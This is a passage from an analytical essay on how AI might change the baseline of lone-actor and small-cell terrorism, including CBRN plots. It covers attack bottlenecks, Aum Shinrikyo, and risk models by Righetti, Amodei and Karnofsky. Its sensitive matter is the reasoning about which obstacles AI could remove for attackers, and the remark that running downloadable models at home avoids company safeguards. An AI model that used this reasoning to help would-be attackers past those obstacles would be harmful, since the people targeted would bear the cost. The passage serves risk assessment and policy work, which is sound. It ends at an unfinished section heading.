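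A modest effect would also be hard to detect. Suppose a new technology raised the share of US public mass shootings that kill at least eight people from 15 to 20 percent. Even if we knew the original share exactly, we would need about 430 shootings for a four-in-five chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. At the rate of the 2010s, it would take more than 70 years for that many shootings to occur.

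The same limits apply to measuring AI's effect. US mass killings fell while chatbots spread, but this doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because a few additional deaths would be too few to notice in the totals. A trend in deaths also can't show that an attacker overcame one obstacle and then failed at the next. Analysts have to examine individual plots to find that, including those that killed nobody.

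## Finding what held past attackers back

An analyst has to study the plots that went wrong to find out what stopped past attackers or kept their attacks small. Everyone who carried out a deadly attack had enough skill, the necessary materials and the nerve to go through with it, so successful attacks can show what an attacker needs, but not which of those things most would-be attackers lack.

Suppose 100 people plan an attack. Ninety give up because they can't get the materials, and ten succeed. All ten had the materials and a map of the city. Someone who studied only those ten couldn't tell that materials were scarce and maps were not. In *Countering Terrorism*, Martha Crenshaw and Gary LaFree similarly compare the attacks the public hears about to the tip of an iceberg.

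### Five kinds of bottleneck

| Bottleneck | What the attacker lacks | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | The knowledge and practical ability to do the work | The attacker tries and makes a mistake |
| Materials | A weapon, supplies or the money for them | The plotter looks for them without success |
| Planning and secrecy | A workable plan that nobody else discovers | Police, relatives or strangers step in |
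| Access | A way to reach the intended victims | The plotter gives up on one target and picks another |
| Resolve | The will to go through with it | The plotter drops the idea of violence altogether |

The categories overlap. Money can buy materials, and a job can provide both skills and access, as it did for the Germanwings co-pilot. Skills include both knowledge that people can write down and tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that people gain mainly through practice. Researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters.

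Attackers can have weaknesses that don't stop them. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) examined 55 people in Europe and North America whom researchers commonly regard as lone actors. At least 86 percent told others about their extremist convictions, and only 26 percent clearly tried to keep their plot secret. Yet 74 percent went on to attack, so at least 60 percent of the sample both told others about their convictions and attacked. Their carelessness gave other people a chance to stop them, but often nobody did.

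### Reading failed, foiled and abandoned plots

START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Like T2V, it separates failed plots from foiled ones, but a single plot can count as partly failed, partly foiled and partly successful. Eighty-two percent of the plots were foiled at least in part. Only six plots, or 5 percent, failed entirely because of the plotters' own mistakes or second thoughts, and 25 had some success.

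These figures seem to show that the authorities held plotters back far more than incompetence did, but they may understate incompetence because many plots ended early. Of the 114 plots whose progress START could trace, 44 ended before the plotters had got beyond trying to acquire the means to attack, and nobody knows how many of those plotters would have made a mistake later.

To judge how much an obstacle holds attackers back, an analyst should divide the number of plots it stopped by the number that reached it, instead of by the total. Suppose the police stop 80 of 100 plots early, and ten of the remaining 20 fail because the plotters lack skill. Lack of skill stopped half of the plots that got far enough to test it, but a simple tally would make it look like a minor obstacle, with ten failures against 80 for the police. If the plotters in the other 80 cases were no more skilled, 40 of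 those plots would have failed without any police work.

Undercover operations make the evidence even harder to interpret. The authorities knew about 12 of the American plots from the time the plotters first spoke of their intentions, and let them continue to the final stage. In most of these cases, undercover officers supplied harmless weapons and waited for the plotters to collect or use them. These cases are good evidence of the plotters' resolve, but they can't show whether the plotters would have found real weapons by themselves.

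When researchers hear about abandoned plots, they can use them to distinguish a lack of resolve from the other bottlenecks. People who give up one plan and start on an easier one still have the will to attack, so they probably lacked the skills, materials or access for the first. People who give up violence altogether are more likely to have lost their resolve, but they may have lost it because the plan was too difficult. Schuurman and colleagues treat motivation and ability as connected because most people can't stay committed to a plan unless they believe they can carry it out.

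### Why people acting alone choose simple means

A group can divide the work of an attack, while a person acting alone has to supply everything. To see roughly how this affects the choice of plan, suppose a demanding plan requires certain skills, materials and access, each available to one plotter in five. Each participant also has an 80 percent chance of keeping the secret and going through with the attack. A group needs only one member with each skill or resource, but every member has to keep the secret and go through with it.

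A simpler plan might require only things that nine plotters in ten have. If all these chances are independent, the chance of completing each plan is:

| | One person | Five people |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding plan | 0.6% | 10% |
| Simple plan | 58% | 33% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. A group has a large advantage when the requirements are hard to meet. When they are easy, extra members help little and add the risk that one of them talks or backs out. A person acting alone therefore has a strong reason to choose a simple plan.

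The evidence on real lone actors fits this account. Only 15 percent of the people Schuurman and colleagues studied had a military or paramilitary background, and only 13 percent took steps to raise extra money. At least 35 percent had some training with weapons, and the true share could be as high as 64 percent because the researchers found no information on another 29 percent. Michael Becker analysed 84 lone-actor attacks in the United States between 1940 and 2012 for Lawfare and found that attackers tended to choose places they already knew from their daily lives, which made access easier.

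Secrecy is the one requirement that is easier to meet alone. CNA notes that lone actors are harder to catch because they leave a smaller footprint. Schuurman and colleagues cite an analysis of 476 terrorist incidents in the United States that found groups carried out three times as many preparatory acts as lone actors. Lone actors probably prepare less partly because their plans are simpler.

In START's data on jihadist plots, 63 percent of the people classed as definite or possible lone actors had some success, compared with 21 percent of all plots. That gap probably overstates lone actors' advantage. START did not count people as lone actors if they had met someone they took for a fellow believer, which excludes plotters who met an undercover officer posing as one. The definition therefore removes many foiled plots from the lone-actor group, including plots by people who had no real accomplices.

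At least 29 percent of Schuurman's 55 people had help with their preparations, so they would not count as lone actors under the definition used here. Their need for help suggests that one person often can't supply everything. The sample may also make lone actors look more careless than they are. The researchers chose most cases because a lot of information was available about the planning, and people who hide their planning well leave less of it. Schuurman and colleagues warn that the few who keep their plans secret are among the most dangerous.

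### Plots involving CBRN weapons

CBRN plots are useful for studying what holds attackers back because many of the plotters tried something difficult, and START records plots that never became attacks. The databases that Binder reviewed in January 2025 contain 593 events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks and 309 never reached an attempt. Lone individuals were responsible for about 84 of the 593 events (14.2 percent) and small cells for about 46 (7.8 percent).

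The attacks caused 546 known deaths from CBRN effects in 35 years, or about 1.9 per attack. START could confirm such deaths in only 65 attacks, or 23 percent, and lacked the information to count deaths in 28 attacks. The average mostly reflects attacks by organisations, and at least 43 percent of the attacks took place during an active insurgency.

The number of events rose quickly in the early 1990s and has generally declined since about 2000. The last year with more than ten was 2017. Technical information became much easier to find over the same period, so the decline suggests that more than a lack of information held plotters back. But this is weak evidence. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State account for the main surges in attacks, and the totals fell when those organisations declined, regardless of what individuals could do. Recent counts may also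 be incomplete.

Binder concludes that the people involved generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills or experience. The data on education can't confirm or refute this. START has records of 541 people going back to 1932 but knows the education of only 148. Of those, 105 had at least some university education, including 54 who had done postgraduate study. The shares may be lower in the whole group, because journalists are more likely to mention a plotter's education if it is impressive. A degree in an unrelated subject would also be of little practical use.

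The plotters themselves abandoned 32 of the 593 plots, as far as START could tell. In 12 of these cases (37.5 percent), they went on to plot an attack with conventional weapons. These plotters still wanted to attack, so something about the original plan probably stopped them. START has no confirmed later plot for the other 20 cases, which could mean that the plotters gave up violence or that nobody discovered what they did next.

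An obstacle can therefore change an attack without preventing it. If a plotter switches from an ambitious plan to a simple one, the expected death toll may fall to that of an ordinary attack. Binder suspects that some people who carried out conventional attacks had first considered CBRN weapons, though nobody has shown how many. If there were many, the databases would greatly understate how often people give up such plans because they are too difficult.

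### Ambitions that match abilities

*An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) used earlier versions of START's data to compare lone actors and small cells with formal organisations. The lone actors and cells plotted CBRN attacks less often, and their plots were cruder and smaller. They also largely matched their ambitions to their abilities. At a public talk about the research, Pinson said they "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares".

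Their plots also led to attacks somewhat more often, 51 percent of the time compared with 42 percent for formal organisations, according to START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, a summary of that talk. The figures cover 458 events between 1990 and 2011. Only about 64 of these involved lone actors and cells, so the 51 percent figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and the difference could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show greater ability, because people who choose plans they can manage should finish them more often.

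If people avoid plans that are beyond them, few failures at the hardest plans will be recorded, and an analyst could mistake that for a lack of interest. Greater ability might then lead to more ambitious plots, as well as more success with the old ones. Schuurman and colleagues found some support for this. Many of the lone actors they studied seem to have started gathering the means for an attack before giving much thought to what the attack would be.

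### Untrained people who killed several others

Some of START's own findings count against the view that a lack of skill keeps death tolls low. Binder identifies 12 individuals whose CBRN plots each killed at least five people. They killed 203 people in all, about 17 each on average. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives. Only one was known to have an advanced education, and Binder judged from the public record that the others probably had none.

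The average of 17 isn't directly comparable with the usual death toll per attack, since one plot can involve several attacks. The 12 who killed five or more people are about 9 percent of the 136 criminally motivated individuals START lists as having acted alone. The true share is probably lower, because START can list only people the authorities identified, and investigators work hardest to identify those who have killed several people.

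The database includes only 27 lone individuals with a known ideology, too few to infer that ideological attackers are less capable. If each had the same 9 percent chance of killing at least five people, there would still be about an 8 percent chance that none of them did. Binder thinks most ideological attackers have about the same technical ability as most criminals.

Access may explain some of these deaths better than education does. START has also built a pilot database of 71 criminal CBRN events, mostly between 2014 and 2023, with at least 64 deaths. Individuals were responsible for 87.3 percent of the events, and Binder was struck by how many involved insiders. Binder notes that some offenders caused many casualties unintentionally, through ignorance or indifference, so the death toll in those cases is a poor measure of what the offender could have planned.

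These cases show that an attacker doesn't always need advanced training to kill several people. They can't show how often untrained people succeed, because START began with publicly reported cases and added some older ones that stood out. They also don't show that an untrained person could kill hundreds. The 12 individuals are best treated as evidence against judging how dangerous someone is by whether they have a degree.

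### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had much of what individuals lack, which makes it a useful test even though it was far too large to count as a small cell. According to a 2026 article by the journalist Peter Bergen for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the cult had tens of thousands of followers, access to hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and scientists recruited from among the best students in Japan. Its chemical weapon attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 killed 13 people, by Bergen's count.

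Thirteen deaths is a low toll given the cult's resources and ambitions, but it is higher than in most deadly attacks. In Clauset and Woodard's data, only 7.5 percent of deadly attacks killed ten or more people. Bergen argues that money and scientific training did not produce a weapon of mass destruction, which suggests that other barriers were high.

A lack of resolve does not seem to have held Aum Shinrikyo back. In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. Its biological programme was the most extensive anyone had discovered outside a government, yet it failed.

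The most detailed explanation comes from the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she attributes the limited results of several weapons programmes to their management, social environment and organisation of work. Secrecy made these problems worse by restricting the sharing of knowledge. She developed the argument in a 2014 book about the American, Soviet, Iraqi, South African and Aum programmes. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) review the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*.

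In Egert's summary, the smaller secret programmes chose people for loyalty over competence, made decisions out of fear, and organised their work to avoid detection rather than to get results. Their leaders understood little of what they were asking for. Aum had the same problems more severely, and it had no state support. When it moved part of its work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area for security reasons, it lost know-how its members had built up in Tokyo.

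Aum's failure is only partial evidence that a person acting alone would fail. An individual will nearly always have less money, labour and know-how than Aum had. But the organisational causes of Aum's failure apply less to someone working alone, who has no manager to fear, doesn't have to choose between loyal and competent colleagues, and can't lose knowledge because a team has split up. We therefore can't infer from Aum's failure how an individual with the right skills would have done. It does show that money and scientific qualifications were not enough.

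Beliefs about difficulty can also influence who tries. Egert quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, as writing that the group took an interest in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to emphasise the difficulty instead, to discourage attempts. Alexander Montgomery, another of the reviewers, wonders whether it would be better to let such groups waste their time, since the attempt also reveals their intentions. Binder's figures on abandoned plots give Montgomery some support, because people who give up on an unworkable plan may turn to one that works. But leaving them alone is risky, because the plan might turn out to be workable.

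### Was knowledge or execution the tighter limit?

The dispute over Aum is part of a larger one about what has held back attackers seeking biological weapons. Making information easier to obtain could remove the most important obstacle if information is what they mainly lacked, but it would help much less if they mainly lacked the ability to carry out the work.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the obstacle is execution. She argues that written instructions leave out much of what their writers know, including habits the writers may not notice. Staff at one Soviet site had extensive instructions for a weapon designed at another institute, but they could not make it until the designers came to work beside them, and it took five years to achieve production. Some know-how is also spread across a team, so no one member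 has all of it. She infers that no individual can have every form of knowledge that such a project requires.

The book's reviewers largely accept her account, but Jacques Hymans points out that she never defines success. Her main cases are states that wanted weapons an army could use, and a programme can fall short of that standard and still be dangerous. So her evidence can't show how reliably the same barriers would stop an attacker willing to settle for less. Hymans and another reviewer, Montgomery, also ask how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its management was as bad as she describes. Still, Hymans dismissed the idea of a lone actor making a true weapon of mass destruction at home as a "complete Hollywood fantasy".

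On the other side, Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put too much weight on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who completed complex technical work for an attack, and past efforts to document difficult laboratory work. They conclude from these that words can convey the main things needed for a technical project to succeed.

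Their Norwegian case shows that a determined individual can sometimes do such work. But they chose it because the man succeeded, so it can't show how many others tried and failed. Schuurman and colleagues describe the 2011 Norway attacker as exceptional among lone actors. Success at one technical task also doesn't show that a person could manage a different one, let alone a long series of them.

The two sides disagree more about how much know-how people can put into words than about the facts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can explain some of it when they work side by side, but thinks much of the rest comes only from long practice. Brent and McKelvey think language can carry more of it than most assessments assume. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes a position in between. It says AI's usefulness will probably vary with the stage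 of the work and the attacker's existing abilities, and identifies the move from design to the physical world as a significant bottleneck.

The behaviour of trained biologists offers some evidence about what held past attackers back, though it may not settle the question. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctoral graduates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history is a series of attacks in 2001 that killed five people, for which the FBI held a government scientist solely responsible. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them this way.

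That is good evidence that resolve is scarce, but poor evidence about how hard the work is. At the current rate, American universities train about 100,000 such graduates in a decade. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a biological attack if able to. A group of 100,000 graduates would include 0.1 such people on average, with a 90 percent chance of including none. We would therefore expect almost no attacks by experts even if every expert could succeed. At the same rate, a population of 100 million would include 100 such people, so the need for expertise could be preventing many attempts even though experts almost never attack.

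On balance, the historical cases suggest that execution limited attackers more than knowledge did for the most demanding weapons. Aum and several governments had educated staff and written knowledge but still struggled to get results. This conclusion rests on a handful of programmes, most of them far larger than a small cell, and several things went wrong in each.

Most lone attackers chose plans that required little specialist knowledge or difficult practical work. Neither seems to have been the main limit on the attacks they usually carry out. Far more people could have met those requirements than ever tried, so a lack of resolve must have held most of them back. In the American jihadist plots, the authorities stopped most of those who did start planning.

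## Working out which part of the baseline AI could change

Most lone attackers chose plans that needed little specialist knowledge, so a chatbot that only made information easier to find would have changed little for them. It could matter more to people who gave up on harder plans or never considered them. To keep these effects apart, an analyst can split expected harm into three factors:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

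Here the attempt rate is the number of attacks people try each year, the success rate is the share of those attacks that kill anyone, and severity is the average number of deaths in the attacks that kill. In Cengiz and Karademir's data, lone actors tried about 62 attacks a year. Of those attacks, 28 percent killed someone, and the deadly ones killed 3.64 people on average. Multiplying these figures gives about 63 deaths a year.

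### How the factors combine

If AI doubles one factor and leaves the others unchanged, deaths double. Because the factors multiply, a 10 percent rise in each raises deaths by 33 percent, to about 84 a year.

The success rate has a ceiling, unlike the number of attempts and their severity. If every one of those attacks had killed someone, deaths would have been 3.6 times as high, or about 226 a year.

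These are also the harder factors to estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modeled cyberattacks with similar factors, measuring economic damage instead of deaths. In seven of its nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage, and no single factor explained most of the increase. Nine cybersecurity experts consulted for one scenario disagreed much more about how AI would change the number of attackers, attempts and losses than about how it would change the chance of success.

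The factors can also move in opposite directions. Suppose AI leads another 62 people a year to attack, and they are half as likely as existing attackers to kill anyone. The success rate falls from 28 to 21 percent, but annual deaths rise from 63 to about 95. An analyst who tracked only the success rate would conclude that attackers had become less dangerous.

### Which factors AI is likely to raise

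Kempkey and colleagues judge how AI help with planning would affect each factor for catastrophic terrorism. In the near term, they see a "realistic possibility" that attempts and success rates will rise, which means a 40 to 50 percent chance on the British intelligence scale they use. They think a rise in severity is unlikely. In a future with more capable AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, they consider rises in attempts and success "likely or probable" (55 to 75 percent) and a rise in severity a realistic possibility.

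They expect these effects because a chatbot can answer plotters' questions in private. Plotters could rarely get both before, since a manual can't answer questions and a human adviser might talk to the police. Severity is harder to raise because someone still has to do the physical work without being noticed.

The ratings indicate confidence that a factor will rise, but not the size of the rise. A "likely" rise in attempts could be 1 percent or tenfold.

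Kempkey and colleagues are more confident about the near-term effect of combat experience than about that of AI. They think skills learned in war zones will probably raise the success rate of attacks elsewhere. They cite Thomas Hegghammer, who found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad returned to join a plot at home, but that plots with such veterans were more likely to kill. Veterans may also be more committed than other plotters, so practice may explain only part of the difference. Still, the finding fits the evidence that execution limited attackers more than knowledge did.

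### Why a small shift in the tail matters

A rise in severity could matter most even if it is the least likely of the three. To show why, the table uses the worldwide power law for attacks with at least 10 deaths to compare the 40-year baseline with two assumed changes. In one, people attempt twice as many attacks. In the other, the number of attacks stays the same but α falls from 2.4 to 2.2, which makes very deadly attacks less rare.

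| | Baseline | Twice the attempts | α falls to 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with at least 10 deaths | 994 | 1,988 | 994 |
| Average deaths in those attacks | 35 | 35 | 60 |
| Expected attacks with at least 2,749 deaths | 0.38 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| Chance of at least one such attack | 32% | 53% | 69% |

Doubling attempts doubles the expected number of attacks as deadly as September 11, while the small change in α triples it. The two changes have the same effect on the expected number of attacks with at least 320 deaths, and doubling attempts matters more when the threshold is lower.

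Doubling attempts still causes more deaths in total than the change in α, because it also doubles the number of large attacks. The change in α adds about 25,000 expected deaths over 40 years. If AI added only ordinary lone attacks, which kill 0.62 to 1.02 people each on average, it would take 24,000 to 40,000 extra attacks to cause as many deaths, or 600 to 1,000 a year.

Both changes are assumptions, as nobody has shown that AI has doubled attempts or lowered α. The result also depends on a curve with no upper limit on deaths per attack. With α at 2.2, about a third of the expected deaths come from attacks at least as deadly as September 11, including some far deadlier than any on record. If we count only deaths in smaller attacks, the change in α raises the total by 29 percent instead of 71 percent.

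### Matching AI to the bottlenecks

To judge whether such changes are plausible, an analyst has to ask which of the five bottlenecks AI could ease.

| Bottleneck | What AI could plausibly change | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Explanations, and advice when something goes wrong | Practice and physical work |
| Materials | Some help with raising money, mainly through fraud | Acquiring things without attracting attention |
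| Planning and secrecy | Faster research, and advice without a human adviser | Careless talk and police work |
| Access | Little | Physical security and staff checks |
| Resolve | Encouragement for people who already have a grievance | Fear, second thoughts and other people's influence |

The case that AI could change the baseline is strongest for skills and planning. CSIS expects AI to organise and personalise information that is mostly online already, and to help users work through problems. Materials and access depend more on the physical world. Kempkey and colleagues note that current agents can't get past purchase checks or strong physical security by themselves.

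AI's effect on resolve is harder to judge. CSIS suggests that AI's most important social effect may be on radicalisation, because a chatbot can spend months as a companion, confirming someone's grievances and encouraging commitment. It adds that most isolated people never become terrorists and that extremist material rarely leads to violence by itself. But a lack of resolve stops far more people than a lack of skill does, so even a slight effect on resolve could produce more ordinary attacks than technical advice would.

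The earlier invented example of a person acting alone shows how much depends on the remaining obstacles. The person had a 20 percent chance of meeting each requirement of the demanding plan and a 90 percent chance of meeting each requirement of the simple one. For either plan, the chance of keeping the secret and going through with it was 80 percent.

| Bottlenecks AI removes | Demanding plan succeeds | Simple plan succeeds |
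|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 58% |
| Skills | 3% | 65% |
| Skills and materials | 16% | 72% |
| Skills, materials and access | 80% | 80% |

If every plotter had the necessary skills, the demanding plan would be five times as likely to succeed, but it would still fail 97 percent of the time. The simple plan would be only 11 percent more likely to succeed, because most plotters already had the skills for it.

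Suppose the demanding plan would kill ten times as many people as the simple plan if it succeeded. If only the skills obstacle is removed, the simple plan still causes more expected deaths. If materials also become easy to get, the demanding plan causes more than twice as many expected deaths as the simple one. AI could therefore have little visible effect until the last hard obstacle is removed, and a large effect soon after.

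### Novices, trained people, small cells and insiders

The same AI system will help some people much more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists already have the basic skills, so they mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. The review also finds that AI helps more with computer work than with laboratory work.

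An analyst should be wary of treating "novices" as one group. A science graduate and someone who left school at 16 may both lack the relevant experience, but the graduate may be able to follow advice that the other person can't. If the largest gains go to people with some training, a forecast based on complete novices will underestimate those gains.

Small cells can combine AI's help with their members' different skills and resources. In the invented example, five people without AI complete the demanding plan 10 percent of the time. If AI supplies the skills, two people complete it 8 percent of the time, and one person 3 percent. The pair does nearly as well as the team of five, with fewer people who might give the plot away. One person does worse because they still lack the materials and access that other members would provide.

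Insiders already have access and, according to the biosecurity review, may also bypass the checks and monitoring that stop others. Safeguards on AI models therefore offer less protection against them. A trained insider such as the Germanwings co-pilot would gain little from AI, but one without the relevant skills could gain a lot. In the example, that person's chance of completing the demanding plan would rise from zero to 16 percent if AI supplied the skills.

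### When skill stops being rare

The most worrying forecasts depend on the same person having both the skill and the wish to kill many people. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, argues that only a small share of the population has the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and that even fewer also want to. An AI system that could advise as well as a human expert would in effect give that expertise to anyone with access to it.

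In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that skill and the desire to kill may be negatively correlated. Someone capable of causing a catastrophe probably has years of education, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a "disturbed loner" usually lacks the discipline to acquire such skills. AI could give the loner those skills without the reasons for restraint that tend to come with them.

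In the earlier example of biology graduates, 100 people in a population of 100 million would attempt a biological attack if they could, but on average only 0.1 of them would be among the 100,000 graduates. If AI gave one in ten of those 100 people the skills, about ten would have both skill and motive, even though nobody's motives had changed.

One objection to a negative correlation between skill and motive is that many known terrorists were well educated. Amodei replies that if an attack requires great skill, everyone who succeeds will be skilled, however rare the motive is among skilled people. His point is fair, but it also means that data on successful attackers can't show whether the correlation exists.

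In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, quantifies the argument for epidemics that an individual or very small group starts on purpose. Righetti compares a baseline with a future in which AI, without added safeguards, can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning.

| | Baseline | With AI coaching |
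|---|---|---|
| People capable of such an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90 percent interval for deaths | 146–35,000 | 1,200–305,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti expects the newly capable people to be less likely to try. In the baseline, he assumes that a capable specialist with a doctorate is ten times as likely to make an attempt in a given year as a capable science or engineering graduate. Amodei assumes the opposite, that the specialist is less likely to try.

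Righetti's result shows that the argument doesn't need a negative correlation between skill and inclination to attack. With his central inputs, people without specialist doctorates would make slightly under half of the attempts in the baseline and about nine in ten with AI coaching. They are less inclined to try, but they so outnumber the specialists that they would make most of the attempts once AI removed the need for specialist skill.

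The inputs are largely judgements. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records gave their own estimates, and their medians rose from 2,000 expected deaths a year to 8,000. They were reviewing Righetti's analysis, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it. As with the bet between Rees and Pinker, a few years without such an epidemic can't show whether the estimates are right.

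These estimates also show how much a forecast depends on rare, extremely deadly attacks. Even Righetti's baseline is about 30 times the 63 deaths a year in the data on lone actors, because nearly all of the expected harm comes from an event that has never happened.

*Who Should We Fear More*, a 2020 paper by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, helps explain when less capable people become the main danger. In its model, a biological attack requires a series of steps, and powerful actors are more likely to complete each one. When an attack requires many steps, these actors are the most likely source, even though they are few. As the number of steps falls, weaker but more numerous actors can quickly become the more likely source.

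Suppose ten powerful actors each have a 90 percent chance of completing any step, and 10,000 weaker ones each have a 30 percent chance. If an attack takes ten steps, we would expect 3.5 successes by powerful actors and 0.06 by weaker ones, but if it takes five, we would expect about six and 24, respectively. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why an AI system that helps with only a few steps might not make lone actors the main threat.

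Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former US defence official, have since argued that the field is "overly focused" on the lone attacker who spreads a virus, leaving threats from states and terrorist groups under-examined. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes their article. Their criticism is about priorities and doesn't show that the danger from individuals is small.

### Would anyone choose to do it?

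Amodei thinks the best objection is that many violent people might never want to carry out a biological attack, even if AI made it possible. It may not fit their fantasies, it could harm them too, and it might take months of patient work. He answers that motives can change, that some ideological attackers are very patient, and that even if the motive is rare, one person who has it is enough.

Amodei also notes that killers copy one another. Serial murder was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, although no new technology caused the change. If he is right, people might ignore a new ability for years and then take it up quickly. He thinks attacks probably won't follow as soon as they become widely possible, so a few years without such attacks would be weak evidence against his argument.

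The number of existing attackers allows a rough estimate of how often AI might lead to a far more destructive attack. Suppose 300 people a year attack alone. If one in 100 of them would switch to a far more destructive plan once AI made it possible, and one in 100 of those attempts succeeded, one would succeed about every 33 years. If both figures were one in ten, three would succeed each year. Nobody has good data on either figure, and the estimate leaves out people who would attack only if they could kill on a huge scale.

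### Modest gains or deadlier attacks

Sceptics expect AI to make attackers more efficient without giving them much new capability. CSIS calls the likely effect on planning "evolutionary rather than transformational". Terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways of communicating but slower to change how they attack. Earlier warnings that they would soon turn to weapons of mass destruction or devastating cyberattacks have mostly not come true.

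A modest gain can still matter if there are many attackers. If AI raised the success rate in the data on lone actors from 28 to 35 percent, deaths would rise by a quarter, or about 16 a year. An increase this small would be consistent with the sceptics' forecast and hard to detect.

Others expect larger effects from ordinary weapons. In *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that AI companies pay too much attention to weapons of mass destruction. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which he says killed five people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He also compares the San Bernardino attack, which killed 14, with the Islamic State's attacks in Paris, which killed 130. He attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning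 and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

The comparison of Boston with Oklahoma City is weak evidence for the value of information. Boston, the less deadly attack, came 18 years later, when the internet had made information much easier to find. Brobst also says that the Oklahoma City attackers learned partly from military training, which is more like practice than like anything a chatbot can explain. The attackers in Paris had the support of a large organisation, so the comparison involving Paris is as much evidence about organisations as about knowledge.

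Choosing pairs with very different death tolls also exaggerates what better planning could achieve. If death tolls follow a power law, a few attacks will be many times deadlier than the rest whatever the cause. To test Brobst's explanation, an analyst would need a large set of attacks, including failed ones, and a measure of each attacker's knowledge from before the attack.

Brobst makes a stronger case in asking companies to consider how likely a threat is as well as how bad it could be. Ordinary attacks happen every year, and more people would die if a technology made them slightly deadlier, even if it never contributed to a catastrophe.

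### Which sceptical arguments weaken as agents improve

The argument that the information is already online weakens first, because an agent can do more than retrieve it. Amodei compares the danger to technical support, in which an adviser guides someone through a long process and helps when it goes wrong. Agents can also do some of the work themselves. Kempkey and colleagues point to laboratory systems that plan experiments, run them on robotic equipment and use the results to improve them. But these systems work in well-equipped laboratories with their owners' permission, which a lone attacker would usually lack.

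AI agents could also weaken the argument about patience. If they shorten a task from weeks to hours, as Kempkey and colleagues think possible, fewer plotters will lose interest or attract attention before they finish. In Clauset's simple model of planning, α falls when more plots survive each extra month. AI could therefore make the tail heavier by speeding up planning, though only for plots in which planning takes most of the time.

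Attackers' preference for simple methods is less reassuring if it only reflects what they can manage, because they may choose difficult methods once AI makes them easier. Many organisations hold back for fear of losing supporters, but CSIS sees a greater danger in nihilistic people and cults that want mass death for its own sake and have no supporters to lose.

Company safeguards may also become a weaker barrier. A company can refuse requests and report users only if they use its systems. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models that anyone could download from one website, Hugging Face, in May 2026, and thinks the newest are probably not far behind the largest companies' models. Most of these downloadable models would give an attacker little help. But a plotter who runs a capable one at home can get advice without any company being able to notice, which removes one of the main disadvantages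 of a chatbot compared with a book.

Physical work remains the strongest technical limit on what AI could change. Kempkey and colleagues judged in August 2026 that agents were least developed at carrying out the final stage of an attack in the real world, and that laboratory demonstrations were still far from use against people trying to stop them. They expect the gap to narrow as agents gain more control over robots, purchasing systems and networks. Stress and inexperience also remain obstacles as long as a person has to carry out the attack.

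Defenders will use AI too. CSIS expects it to help investigators connect scattered records, spot suspicious purchases and find extremists online, though it warns of false accusations and excessive surveillance. Karnofsky treats the risk as partly dependent on other defences, such as restrictions on key materials and technologies. If those defences improve as fast as AI does, better AI advice to attackers might not lead to more successful attacks.

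Few people want to kill on a huge scale, and of the limits on such attacks, this one depends least on what AI agents can do. But as the necessary skill becomes more common, preventing attacks depends more on how few people want to commit them.

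## Comparing AI-assisted plots with the baseline

Since 2025, several organisations have collected plots in which someone used AI to prepare for violence. Analysts can now check forecasts about AI against these cases. The collections show that some attackers use chatbots, but not that AI has led to more deaths.

### Collections of AI-assisted plots

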